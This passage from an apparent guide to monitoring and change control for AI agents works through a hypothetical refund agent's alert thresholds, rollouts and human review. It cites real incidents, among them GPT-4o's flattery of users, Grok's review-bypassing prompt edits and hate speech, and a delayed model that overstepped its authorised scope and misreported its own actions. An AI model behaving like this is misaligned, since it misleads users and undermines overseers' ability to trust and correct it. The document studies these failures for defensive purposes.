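An alert at 7 looks like a good compromise. The chance of missing the fault two days in a row is about 1.7%. The auditors look at the previous day's refunds, so the alert would most likely come at the end of the second day, after an extra loss of $12,800 instead of $57,600.

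The choice between nearby thresholds depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose each one takes four hours of staff time at $30 an hour, or $120. Lowering the alert from 7 to 6 adds about 4.4 false alarms a year, at a cost of roughly $530, but catches each bad edit slightly sooner, saving about $500 on average. The lower threshold pays for itself if the retailer expects slightly more than one such edit a year. An alert at 5 would need about three such edits a year to pay for itself. These estimates are rough, but they are a better basis for the threshold than picking a round number.

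A smaller sample makes the alert much less likely to catch the fault. With 50 refunds a day, auditors find an average of 0.5 wrong refunds before the edit and 2.5 after it. An alert at 4 then has a low false alarm rate, about 0.18% a day, but catches the fault on only 24% of days. The alert also weakens if auditors miss wrong refunds. If they recognise only 80% of them in the original sample, the average count after the edit is 8 rather than 10, and an alert at 7 catches the fault on 69% of days instead of 87%.

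The retailer also needs to know its normal error rate, which two weeks of audits can only roughly estimate. If auditors found 28 wrong refunds among 2,800, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 1.4%. At 1.4%, the alert at 7 would give a false alarm about every 41 days instead of every 220. The retailer should recalculate the threshold after a few months, and again if the normal rate changes with the season. Comparing two versions of a prompt before release needs its own sample sizes.

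### A cumulative sum for slower drift

The daily alert often misses small changes. If the share of wrong refunds rises only to 2%, the average count is 4, and the chance of reaching 7 on any day is about 11%. The retailer would need about nine audits on average to notice, at an extra cost of $1,600 a day.

A cumulative sum, a rule from factory quality control, catches such changes sooner because it carries evidence over from one day to the next:

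S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of wrong refunds in the sample on day t, and k is an allowance that the rule subtracts every day. The rule raises an alarm when the sum, S, exceeds a limit, h. S starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a run of good days does not hide a later problem.

The allowance should lie between the normal average and the average the retailer wants to detect. With averages of 2 and 4, k = 3 is a natural choice. On a normal day the count is usually below 3, so the sum falls back towards zero. After the average rises to 4, the sum grows by about 1 a day. The table shows six days at the higher error rate, with h = 5.

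| Day | Wrong refunds in the sample | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 + 6 − 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 + 5 − 3 | 7, alarm |

The daily alert would never have fired, because no daily count reached 7. With these settings, the cumulative sum takes about six days on average to detect a rise to 2%, compared with nine for the daily alert. The cumulative sum also raises false alarms about half as often, roughly once every 410 days.

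The running sum is slower than the daily alert to detect a sudden large fault. Starting from zero, the sum passes 5 on the first day only if the sample contains at least 9 wrong refunds, which happens on 67% of days after the bad edit. The retailer can run both rules on the same audit at no extra cost. Together they would give a false alarm about once every five months.

Neither rule can detect a problem that existed before the audits began. If the agent was already paying 1% of refunds wrongly by then, that rate counts as normal under both rules, and someone has to decide separately whether 20 wrong refunds a day is acceptable.

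### Rare failures and alert fatigue

Auditing a sample misses most rare failures. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's address in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a day. A daily sample of 200 would include such a case about once every 50 days, so the retailer might instead run an automatic detector on every conversation.

Suppose the detector flags 95% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It sounds accurate, but almost every flag is wrong:

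- true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a day
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day.

That is about 100 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged conversation has less than a 1% chance of being bad. The ratio is this poor because the failure's base rate, or how often it occurs, is low. A detector with the same accuracy would do much better on wrong refunds. If 20 of 2,000 refunds were wrong, it would flag about 19 of them along with about 20 correct ones, so roughly half its flags would be right.

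Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on the cost of checking them. Each check takes three minutes and costs $1.50, so the retailer spends about $160 for every leak it finds. That may be worth paying if a leaked address could put a customer in danger.

The greater problem is alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention to alerts. An employee who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 99% of the time, and nothing would obviously go wrong for weeks. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people monitoring a system live may be unable to keep up with its speed and complexity. The workload also grows with the number of conversations, as it does for anyone reviewing an agent's output.

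A second automatic check can reduce the number of flags. If it removes 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones, about six false flags remain for each true one. The check has to use different information from the detector, or it will tend to make the same mistakes. Here it could compare any address in the agent's reply with the address on the customer's account.

The retailer can also monitor the daily number of flags without reading them all. The normal total is about 101, give or take 10. If a fault raised the number of bad conversations from 1 to 50 a day, the total would rise to about 147, far outside the usual range. The detector could therefore warn of a widespread change, even though each flag is weak evidence of a bad conversation.

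Adding signals also increases false alarms. With ten independent signals, each giving a false alarm on 0.45% of days, at least one goes off on about 4% of days. With 50 signals, that rises to about 20%. An operator that adds a few alerts after every incident can reach 50 without anyone having decided to. It helps to record what staff did about each alert, and to retune or remove alerts that have led to no action for several months. Alerts for rare and severe harm are an exception, since the operator would expect them not to go off for months.

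### Agreeing who acts, and when

An alert is of little use if nobody knows how to respond to it. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. The retailer can set a series of thresholds in advance and assign a response to each, with stronger action for stronger evidence.

| Level | Threshold | Owner | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
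| Investigate | 7 or more wrong refunds in the daily audit, or a cumulative sum above 5 | Support manager | Audit another 200 refunds from the same day and check the log of recent changes, within four hours |
| Restrict | 7 or more in the second sample as well, or 10 or more in the first | On-call engineer | Let the agent pay refunds only on recent orders, send the rest to staff, and roll back any change that fits the timing |
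| Switch off | 20 or more in one sample, or refund payments in any hour above three times the usual amount | On-call engineer for the audit, and an automatic switch for the hourly total | Disable the refund tool and save the logs |

The second sample makes it safer to act. When nothing is wrong, the chance that both samples reach 7 on the same day is about 1 in 49,000. After the bad edit, the second sample confirms the first about 87% of the time. The retailer can therefore accept an occasional false alarm at the lowest level, where it takes up a few hours, and still be almost certain that a fault is real before making customers wait.

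The automatic switch covers failures that a daily audit would find too late. The agent normally pays out about $6,700 an hour in refunds, and if a software fault made it repeat the same refunds, the retailer could lose a great deal before the next morning. The prompt edit would not have triggered the switch or a cap on total daily refunds.

The owner of each level needs permission to act without approval. An on-call engineer who has to find a director before disabling the refund tool may lose hours, particularly at a weekend. If the support manager does not respond within the four hours, the alert should pass to the engineer. The retailer also has to decide who may lift a restriction and on what evidence, because the person under most pressure to restore the service may not be the best judge. Two consecutive daily audits below 7 would be reasonable minimum evidence, because the chance of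 passing both would be less than 2% if the error rate were still 5%.

### Borrowed cut-offs

It is tempting to skip these calculations and copy a threshold from another firm or a software vendor. A common example is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether current applicants resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. It compares the share of cases in each category now, a_i, with the share in an earlier reference period, e_i:

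PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major one. Neither cut-off fits the refund agent.

The retailer could apply the index to its audited refunds, classed as "right" or "wrong". If the wrong share rises from 1% to 5%, the index is 0.04 × ln(5) + (−0.04) × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.07. This fivefold rise would count as little change under the usual convention.

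The index can just as easily raise a false alarm. If the share of refund requests that concern gifts rises from 10% to 30% after Christmas, the index is 0.27, which counts as a major change, even if the agent handles gift requests as well as all the others.

The index also depends on sample size. With ten equally common categories and only 100 conversations in each period, it averages about 0.2 when nothing has changed. With 10,000 conversations in each period, it averages about 0.002, so a real shift could raise the index to many times its chance level and still leave it below 0.1.

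The index can still be useful if the retailer sets its own cut-off. The retailer could calculate the index for every day of the past year and set the alert at a level that only three or four ordinary days exceeded. Rao and colleagues note that monitoring depends on the particular use, which they list as a barrier to standard tools. This is also a reason to distrust a cut-off taken from elsewhere until someone has tested it on the operator's own data.

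### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to monitor the systems after release, but the Act does not set numerical thresholds. A provider is, roughly, a firm that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name.

Under the AI Act's current wording, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. It must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, so that the provider can check whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the AI system's technical documentation.

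The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a detailed template for this plan by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this requirement with one for guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have to work out for themselves what an adequate plan contains.

Article 72 keeps the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* opens by saying that the amendments moved the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which is easy to misread as including Article 72. It later specifies that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main requirements for them. Article 72 is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy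 Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also treats it as in force from 2 August 2026.

The duty probably has little effect yet, because providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those requirements begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A provider planning a system for 2028 would still be wise to start measuring now, since it will need a normal error rate to set its thresholds.

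The refund agent appears to fall outside these rules, because the list of high-risk uses does not mention shop refunds. A bank whose credit-scoring system failed in a similar way could fall under them, and under Article 73 on serious incidents. Under that article, providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. While investigating, they must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A firm under this duty should state in its ladder of thresholds who files the report, and save the failing version before anyone patches it.

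## Controlling changes to models, prompts and settings

The daily audit would most likely catch the retailer's bad prompt edit at the end of the second day, after an extra loss of $12,800. Change control could catch it before the agent pays anyone. Its rules have to cover prompts, settings and retrieved documents as well as models.

### From proposal to full release

A full procedure has eight steps, shown here for the refund agent:

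1. Record every version. The retailer numbers each combination of model, system prompt, settings, tools and policy documents, and stores that number with every conversation. It saves the prompt as the model receives it, since software may add text to what an employee wrote.
2. Classify the change by the harm it could do.
3. Test it against the old version. Both versions answer the same past requests, including some that have nothing to do with the purpose of the edit.
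4. Approve it. Someone other than the author compares the results with a pass mark that the retailer set before the test.
5. Release it gradually, starting with a small share of conversations.
6. Let it soak. The change stays at each share for a fixed time, even if the early results look good.
7. Watch it. Auditors check the new version's refunds and compare them with the old version's over the same days.
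8. Keep a rollback ready. The old version stays available, and the on-call engineer can restore it without asking anyone.

| Possible harm | Examples | Checks before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A new picture in the chat window, or other content that never reaches the model | Automatic software tests |
| Medium | Any edit to the system prompt, a new setting, a revised policy document | 500 past refund requests, one approver, gradual rollout |
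| High | A new model, a new tool, a higher payment limit | A larger test, two approvers, a longer soak period |

A change's class depends on what the changed part can affect, whatever the author intended. A form based on the purpose of an edit would have put the bad edit in the lowest class, because its author was thinking only about tone.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI already had most of these steps in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. It scored each new version on fixed sets of questions, had in-house experts talk to it and ran safety tests. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

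The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores a model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no release test measured it. The model did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed those results against the testers' unease and chose to launch.

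The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings, among other measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well in both training and the tests. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also released the update quickly, starting on a Thursday and finishing on the Friday. It then spent the weekend monitoring a version that all users already had, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A slower rollout might not have helped by itself, because a small group had already tried the update and liked it. Someone would also have had to read the conversations and look for flattery.

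Under OpenAI's new rule, problems with hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. The blocking rule could be hard to apply, since testers will often dislike something about a new version. One workable approach is to hold the release until someone turns the objection into a test. If several testers find a model too agreeable, for example, an employee can write 200 questions that each contain a mistaken belief and count how often each version agrees with the mistake.

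In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's behaviour. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model performed worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. It had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

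OpenAI had measured the problem this time, which probably made the decision easier than it was with GPT-4o. The company had also begun testing earlier. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Any firm has a smaller version of this problem, because a manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to lower the pass mark. Once the results are in, the retailer should allow only someone outside the product team to change the mark.

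### Grok and the limits of prompt review

xAI had a review process for prompt changes in 2025, but harmful instructions still reached its Grok chatbot. In February, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a recent recruit and said that the company reverted the line once people pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users could catch the edit because xAI let them see Grok's prompt.

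On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the existing review process. The company made three promises:

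- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The cause was an update to the software around the model that added old instructions to the prompt. xAI released the update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. Its account, reposted in full on the page *groks instructies*, lists the instructions.

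xAI used ablation to find the lines responsible, which means removing parts of a system one at a time and testing what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. As a result, Grok tended to produce more hate speech in threads that were already full of it.

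xAI says that it normally tests the model first and then the whole bot, including its prompt and tools. Its statement does not explain why these tests missed the July update. Publication did not help either. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, found that the line about political correctness was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was publishing them by hand, and Willison recommended an automatic update with each release.

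Monitoring worked, but slowly. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. By then the update had been live for 16 hours.

xAI then deleted the instructions and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, which is a good test of a fix. It also said that it had added monitoring tools and steps before release. US lawmakers asked for details of its testing in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI's head of legal affairs, answering a separate letter from House members, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and mentioned extra testing before release, according to Jewish Insider. These descriptions are too general for an outsider to judge whether the new steps would catch a similar update.

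The retailer can catch changes that bypass review by adding a check just before the standing instructions reach the model. Software calculates a fingerprint of the instructions, a short code that changes if even one character does, and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. If the two differ, the agent stops paying refunds and someone gets an alert. This check would catch both employees' edits and software faults, as long as the person making an edit cannot also replace the approved fingerprint. It would not cover customers' messages or retrieved documents, which vary between conversations.

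### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes with little in common.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Effect | Why Anthropic missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which the company accepted in return for speed |
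| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself | The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | The evaluations in use showed no loss |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

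Lowering the default effort setting was a mistake of judgement. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown slightly less intelligence and much less waiting, but users valued the intelligence more than the shorter wait. The company first tried making the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. It restored the old default after 34 days. A rule agreed in advance, such as reverting if complaints doubled for a week, might have brought it back sooner.

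The reasoning bug was an ordinary programming error. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but the software cleared it on every later turn as well. The error passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

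The length limit is the closest of these changes to the refund agent's bad edit. Opus 4.7 was about to launch and tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company removed the length limit.

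The drop has a plausible explanation, since Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Chance can also explain a drop that appears in only one evaluation out of many. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless change causes at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, and removing a line is easy, so reverting seems right on this evidence.

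Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of each line by removing it. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it will add soak periods, a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

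Line-by-line ablation can miss faults that involve more than one line. Anthropic says the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time would expose a harmful pair if removing either line fixed the problem. But it could miss two lines that each cause the same fault, because the fault would remain after either one was removed. A 40-line prompt contains 780 pairs, too many for most firms to test.

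### Why small tests miss small losses

Suppose the old version passes 80% of an evaluation's tasks and the new one would pass 77% in the long run. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (its significance level). If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is about

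n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of one pass-or-fail result, so the square brackets hold the chance variation from both versions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. They add up to 2.8, so the true gap must be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measured gap.

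n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The tester can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks. Most tasks are then easy or hard for both, and only the tasks on which they disagree carry information about the difference. If the versions disagree on a share q of the tasks, and d is the gap between their pass rates, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

For each task, the difference between the versions is 1 if only the old one passes, −1 if only the new one passes, and 0 otherwise. The variance of that difference is q − d². With disagreement on 10% of tasks,

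n = 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 860

In an average run of 860 tasks, the old version would pass about 56 that the new one fails, and the new version would pass about 30 that the old one fails. The tester has to decide whether that difference could be due to chance.

The table shows the probability of detecting the three-point loss with tests of different sizes.

| Tasks per version | Separate tasks | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
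|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 27% |
| 500 | 21% | 57% |
| 860 | 33% | 80% |
| 2,900 | 79% | over 99% |

So a firm that runs 200 tasks and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether there was a loss of this size. Detecting a loss half as large, 1.5 points, takes roughly four times as many shared tasks, about 3,500. An ablation that removes each line of a 40-line prompt in turn, with 860 tasks each time, takes 34,400 runs.

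It is better to decide on the largest acceptable drop in score and check whether the test can rule it out. Suppose both versions get the same score on 500 shared tasks but disagree on 10% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about 2.8 points either way, so the test can rule out a drop of five points but not a drop of two.

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Ten versions of the same refund request provide less information than ten separate requests. The 10% disagreement is also an assumption, which you can check with a trial run. Running each task several times and averaging the scores reduces the random part of that disagreement.

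The refund edit would be much easier to detect because it raised the error rate fivefold, from 1% to 5%. If each version is tested on separate requests, the formula gives about 280 requests per version. The formula is rough when errors are so few, so the retailer's 500 per version leaves a sensible margin and gives about a 96% chance of detecting the rise.

Adding more tasks would not help if they were the wrong kind. If the bad edit affected only late returns and none of the 500 tasks involved one, the new prompt could pass them all. Anthropic found its 3% drop with a broader set of evaluations but has not published the number of tasks, so we cannot tell whether its original tests were too small or lacked the kind of task that the length limit made harder.

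### Gradual rollout and soak periods

A gradual rollout limits the damage from failures that the test missed. After a day of testing, the retailer might release a prompt edit in stages.

| Share of conversations | Soak period | What the retailer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | Whether the agent crashes or behaves absurdly |
| 10% | 3 days | Whether the share of wrong refunds has risen |
| 50% | 2 days | Whether complaints differ between two equal groups |
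| 100% | None | |

The 10% stage is the main check on the new prompt. The prompt produces 200 refunds a day at that stage, as many as the auditors already check, so they can examine every one for three days. They would expect 6 wrong refunds among 600 at the normal rate and 30 after the bad edit, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If the edit only doubled the rate to 2%, they would expect 12. An alert set at 11 wrong refunds would catch that about 65% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. The old prompt still needs some auditing during those three days, so the retailer should budget for extra hours.

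If nobody acted until the end of that stage, the bad edit would cost about $2,000. Using the new prompt for a smaller share of refunds would take longer to produce the same evidence and cost just as much. In 200 refunds from the new prompt, the retailer pays for about eight extra wrong ones, or $640, whether they take one day at 10% or ten days at 1%. A very small share is most useful against failures that someone would notice at once, such as an agent that insults customers.

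The retailer should assign each customer to one version for the whole rollout, or a conversation might switch prompts halfway through. It should also compare the two groups over the same days. A rise in wrong refunds after Christmas would then appear in both groups, so the retailer would not attribute it to the new prompt.

Finding some faults depends more on how long a test runs than on how many sessions it covers. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a thousand short sessions would have missed it. The refund agent's soak period should include a weekend, if customers behave differently then, and some customers who return to an old conversation. The retailer should also leave time between changes, because if it alters the prompt and the policy document in the same week, a rise in wrong refunds could come from either.

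A stored copy of the old prompt is not enough for a rollback if the refund tool's format has since changed. The retailer can check that a rollback still works by switching one test conversation back to the old version before each release.

### Emergency edits

Sometimes there is no good earlier version to return to. For example, customers may have found wording that gets the agent to pay improper refunds with any prompt the retailer has used. A new prompt that blocked the trick would take a week to test and roll out, and most conversations would remain exposed for much of that time. At the earlier rate of $6,400 a day, the delay would cost about $36,400.

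The retailer could switch off the refund tool while it tests the fix. With staff time at $30 an hour, handling every refund by hand would cost about $5,000 a day, so this saves less than it might seem. A shorter procedure for emergencies makes sense, with a few conditions:

- a second person reads the edit before it goes live
- both versions answer about 50 past requests, which takes minutes
- the edit expires after three days unless it has passed the full test
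- the log records who made the edit, when and why.

Testing an edit on fifty requests can only reveal large failures. If the edit made the agent refuse 30% of valid refunds, about 15 of the 50 would go wrong, which would be obvious. But if it raised the rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 5%, the average would rise from 0.5 errors to 2.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The expiry date therefore matters, because an emergency edit that stays in place becomes a permanent change with almost no testing.

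Restoring the last version known to work should not need the 50 requests, because the retailer has already run that version on real customers.

### Models that the supplier changes

Many suppliers offer both a general model name, which always leads to their latest version, and a dated version that they promise not to retrain. The retailer should use the dated version and treat a move to another version as a high-harm change. The supplier can still change the chips and software that run a dated version, so the retailer also needs its daily evaluation on the live system.

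Suppliers eventually retire dated versions. Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the retailer's version. Staff need perhaps three weeks to test the replacement and adapt the prompt, and two weeks for a longer gradual rollout, which leaves 25 days to fix any problems. A named employee should keep a list of retirement dates and start the work when the notice arrives.

Starting late would also leave the retailer unable to roll back. Once the old version is gone, a retailer that finds a serious fault in the new one can only patch the prompt, switch suppliers or hand the refunds to staff. A second supplier's model is worth testing before then, even if the retailer never expects to use it.

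The retailer needs to retest the prompt with each new model, because a line that helps one model can make another perform worse. Anthropic now tells its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. The retailer can do the same by storing each prompt with the model version it was tested on and blocking any other pairing.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is slow for software that improves with new data. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

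The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The plan has three parts, which the retailer could adapt.

| Part | What a manufacturer describes | A version for the refund agent |
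|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Adding new products to the returns policy document |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests, pass marks and release method for each change | 500 past requests plus 50 about the new products, with at most 1% more wrong refunds than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the protocol limits the risks | Correct answers about new products; a risk that the agent confuses two return deadlines |

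The approver works through the difficult questions once, while nobody is in a hurry. After that, an employee who adds a product runs the tests and releases the change the same day if it passes. If it fails, the employee cannot release it under the plan and has to ask for a full review.

The approach works only for changes that someone can describe in advance. A plan that allowed "improvements to tone" would have covered the bad prompt edit, and only the refund tests in the protocol could have stopped it. The tests should therefore cover at least every harm that the changed part could cause. The retailer would also be approving its own pass mark, with no outside reviewer to reject a weak one as the FDA can for a manufacturer.

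### What the delay costs

Suppose an edit would save the retailer $200 a day by settling conversations faster. One day of testing and six days of gradual rollout would cost the retailer about $1,140 in lost savings, or 5.7 days' worth. The delay is worth it only if enough edits are harmful.

With the daily audit, an edit as bad as the one in the example costs $12,800. Leaving aside staff time, the full procedure saves more than its delay costs if more than about one edit in 11 is that bad. Without the audit, such an edit would cost $57,600, and the threshold would be about one in 50. Running only the 500-request test delays an edit by a day, which costs $200, and catches about 96% of edits that bad. The test saves more than it costs if more than about one edit in 60 is that bad.

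These calculations support testing every prompt edit. The case for adding a six-day rollout is stronger when the test covers the likely failures poorly, the change is of a new kind, or a failure would do serious harm. A retailer with a good test set could reasonably shorten the rollout for small edits to one or two days at 10%.

AI developers face the same trade-off on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. If a delayed model contains fixes for faults in the current one, users are exposed to those faults for longer.

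A slow procedure can also make each release riskier, because people save up changes and submit them together. OpenAI had to work out afterwards how the changes in the GPT-4o update had interacted. If small edits can pass within a day, employees have less reason to bundle them or bypass the procedure.

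## Adding human review that catches errors

Change control tests a prompt once, before release, while human review checks the agent's actions case by case afterward, so the cost of review grows with the number of customers. Review is appealing after a failure because it is easy to understand and a firm can start it the next day. How well it works depends on the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers notice and stop.

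### Forms of review

| Form | In the refund case | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | An employee agrees to each refund over $200 before the retailer pays it | A few actions that are costly or hard to undo | Customers wait, and attention fades when nearly every case is fine |
| Second person's sign-off | Two employees approve a higher payment limit for the agent | Rare changes that affect many customers | The second person may rely on the first |
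| Escalation of uncertain cases | The agent passes a request to staff when the order records conflict | Work in which a small share of cases is difficult | The agent can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty |
| Audit of a sample | An employee checks 200 of the previous day's refunds | Many small, similar actions | The money has usually gone |
| Appeal | A customer asks a person to reconsider a refusal | Decisions that hurt someone who knows about them | Nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour |

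In the refund case, letting the agent choose which orders to escalate would have done little, because after the bad edit it treated late returns as ordinary ones. A fixed rule under which software sends staff every order past its return deadline, whatever the agent has concluded, works better here.

A second sign-off catches more errors when the two reviewers work independently. If each catches 70% of errors, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and catches 91%. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's approval, looks less carefully and catches only 20% of what the first missed, the pair catches 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%. The retailer then pays for two reviews but catches only six percentage points more errors than with one. It should hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided.

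Someone other than the original decision-maker should handle appeals and have the authority to reverse the decision. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as a refused loan. A refused shoe refund would probably not qualify, but the retailer may want to offer an appeal anyway, because its audit of payments cannot find wrong refusals.

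### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

An operator can choose among these forms of review by listing the agent's actions and asking, for each one, how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action | Cost of one mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a return label | Low | Yes | An occasional audit |
| Paying a $60 refund | Low | Rarely, once the bank has paid | A daily audit, with an automatic check of the deadline |
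| Refusing a refund | Moderate, for the customer | Yes, by paying later | Appeal, with some refusals in the audit |
| Paying a $900 refund | High | Rarely | Approval before payment |
| Closing an account for suspected fraud | High, for the customer | Partly | Approval beforehand, and appeal |
| Raising the agent's payment limit | High | Yes, but not the refunds already paid | Two people's sign-off |

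The wrong refunds averaged $80 each but cost $57,600 over nine days. Approving payments this small one by one is expensive. The operator mainly needs to know how common the errors are, and an audit can estimate that from a sample.

The retailer can also make an action easier to undo by delaying it. If it held each refund for two days before sending it to the bank, staff who received an audit alert at the end of the second day could still cancel most of the wrong refunds. Customers would wait two days longer, which is less of a burden if card refunds already take several days to arrive.

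### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon reportedly focused its review on its most critical systems after a series of outages on its shopping site. On 2 March 2026, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, a six-hour outage kept them from paying, seeing prices or using their accounts. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders from the first outage and 6.3 million from the second.

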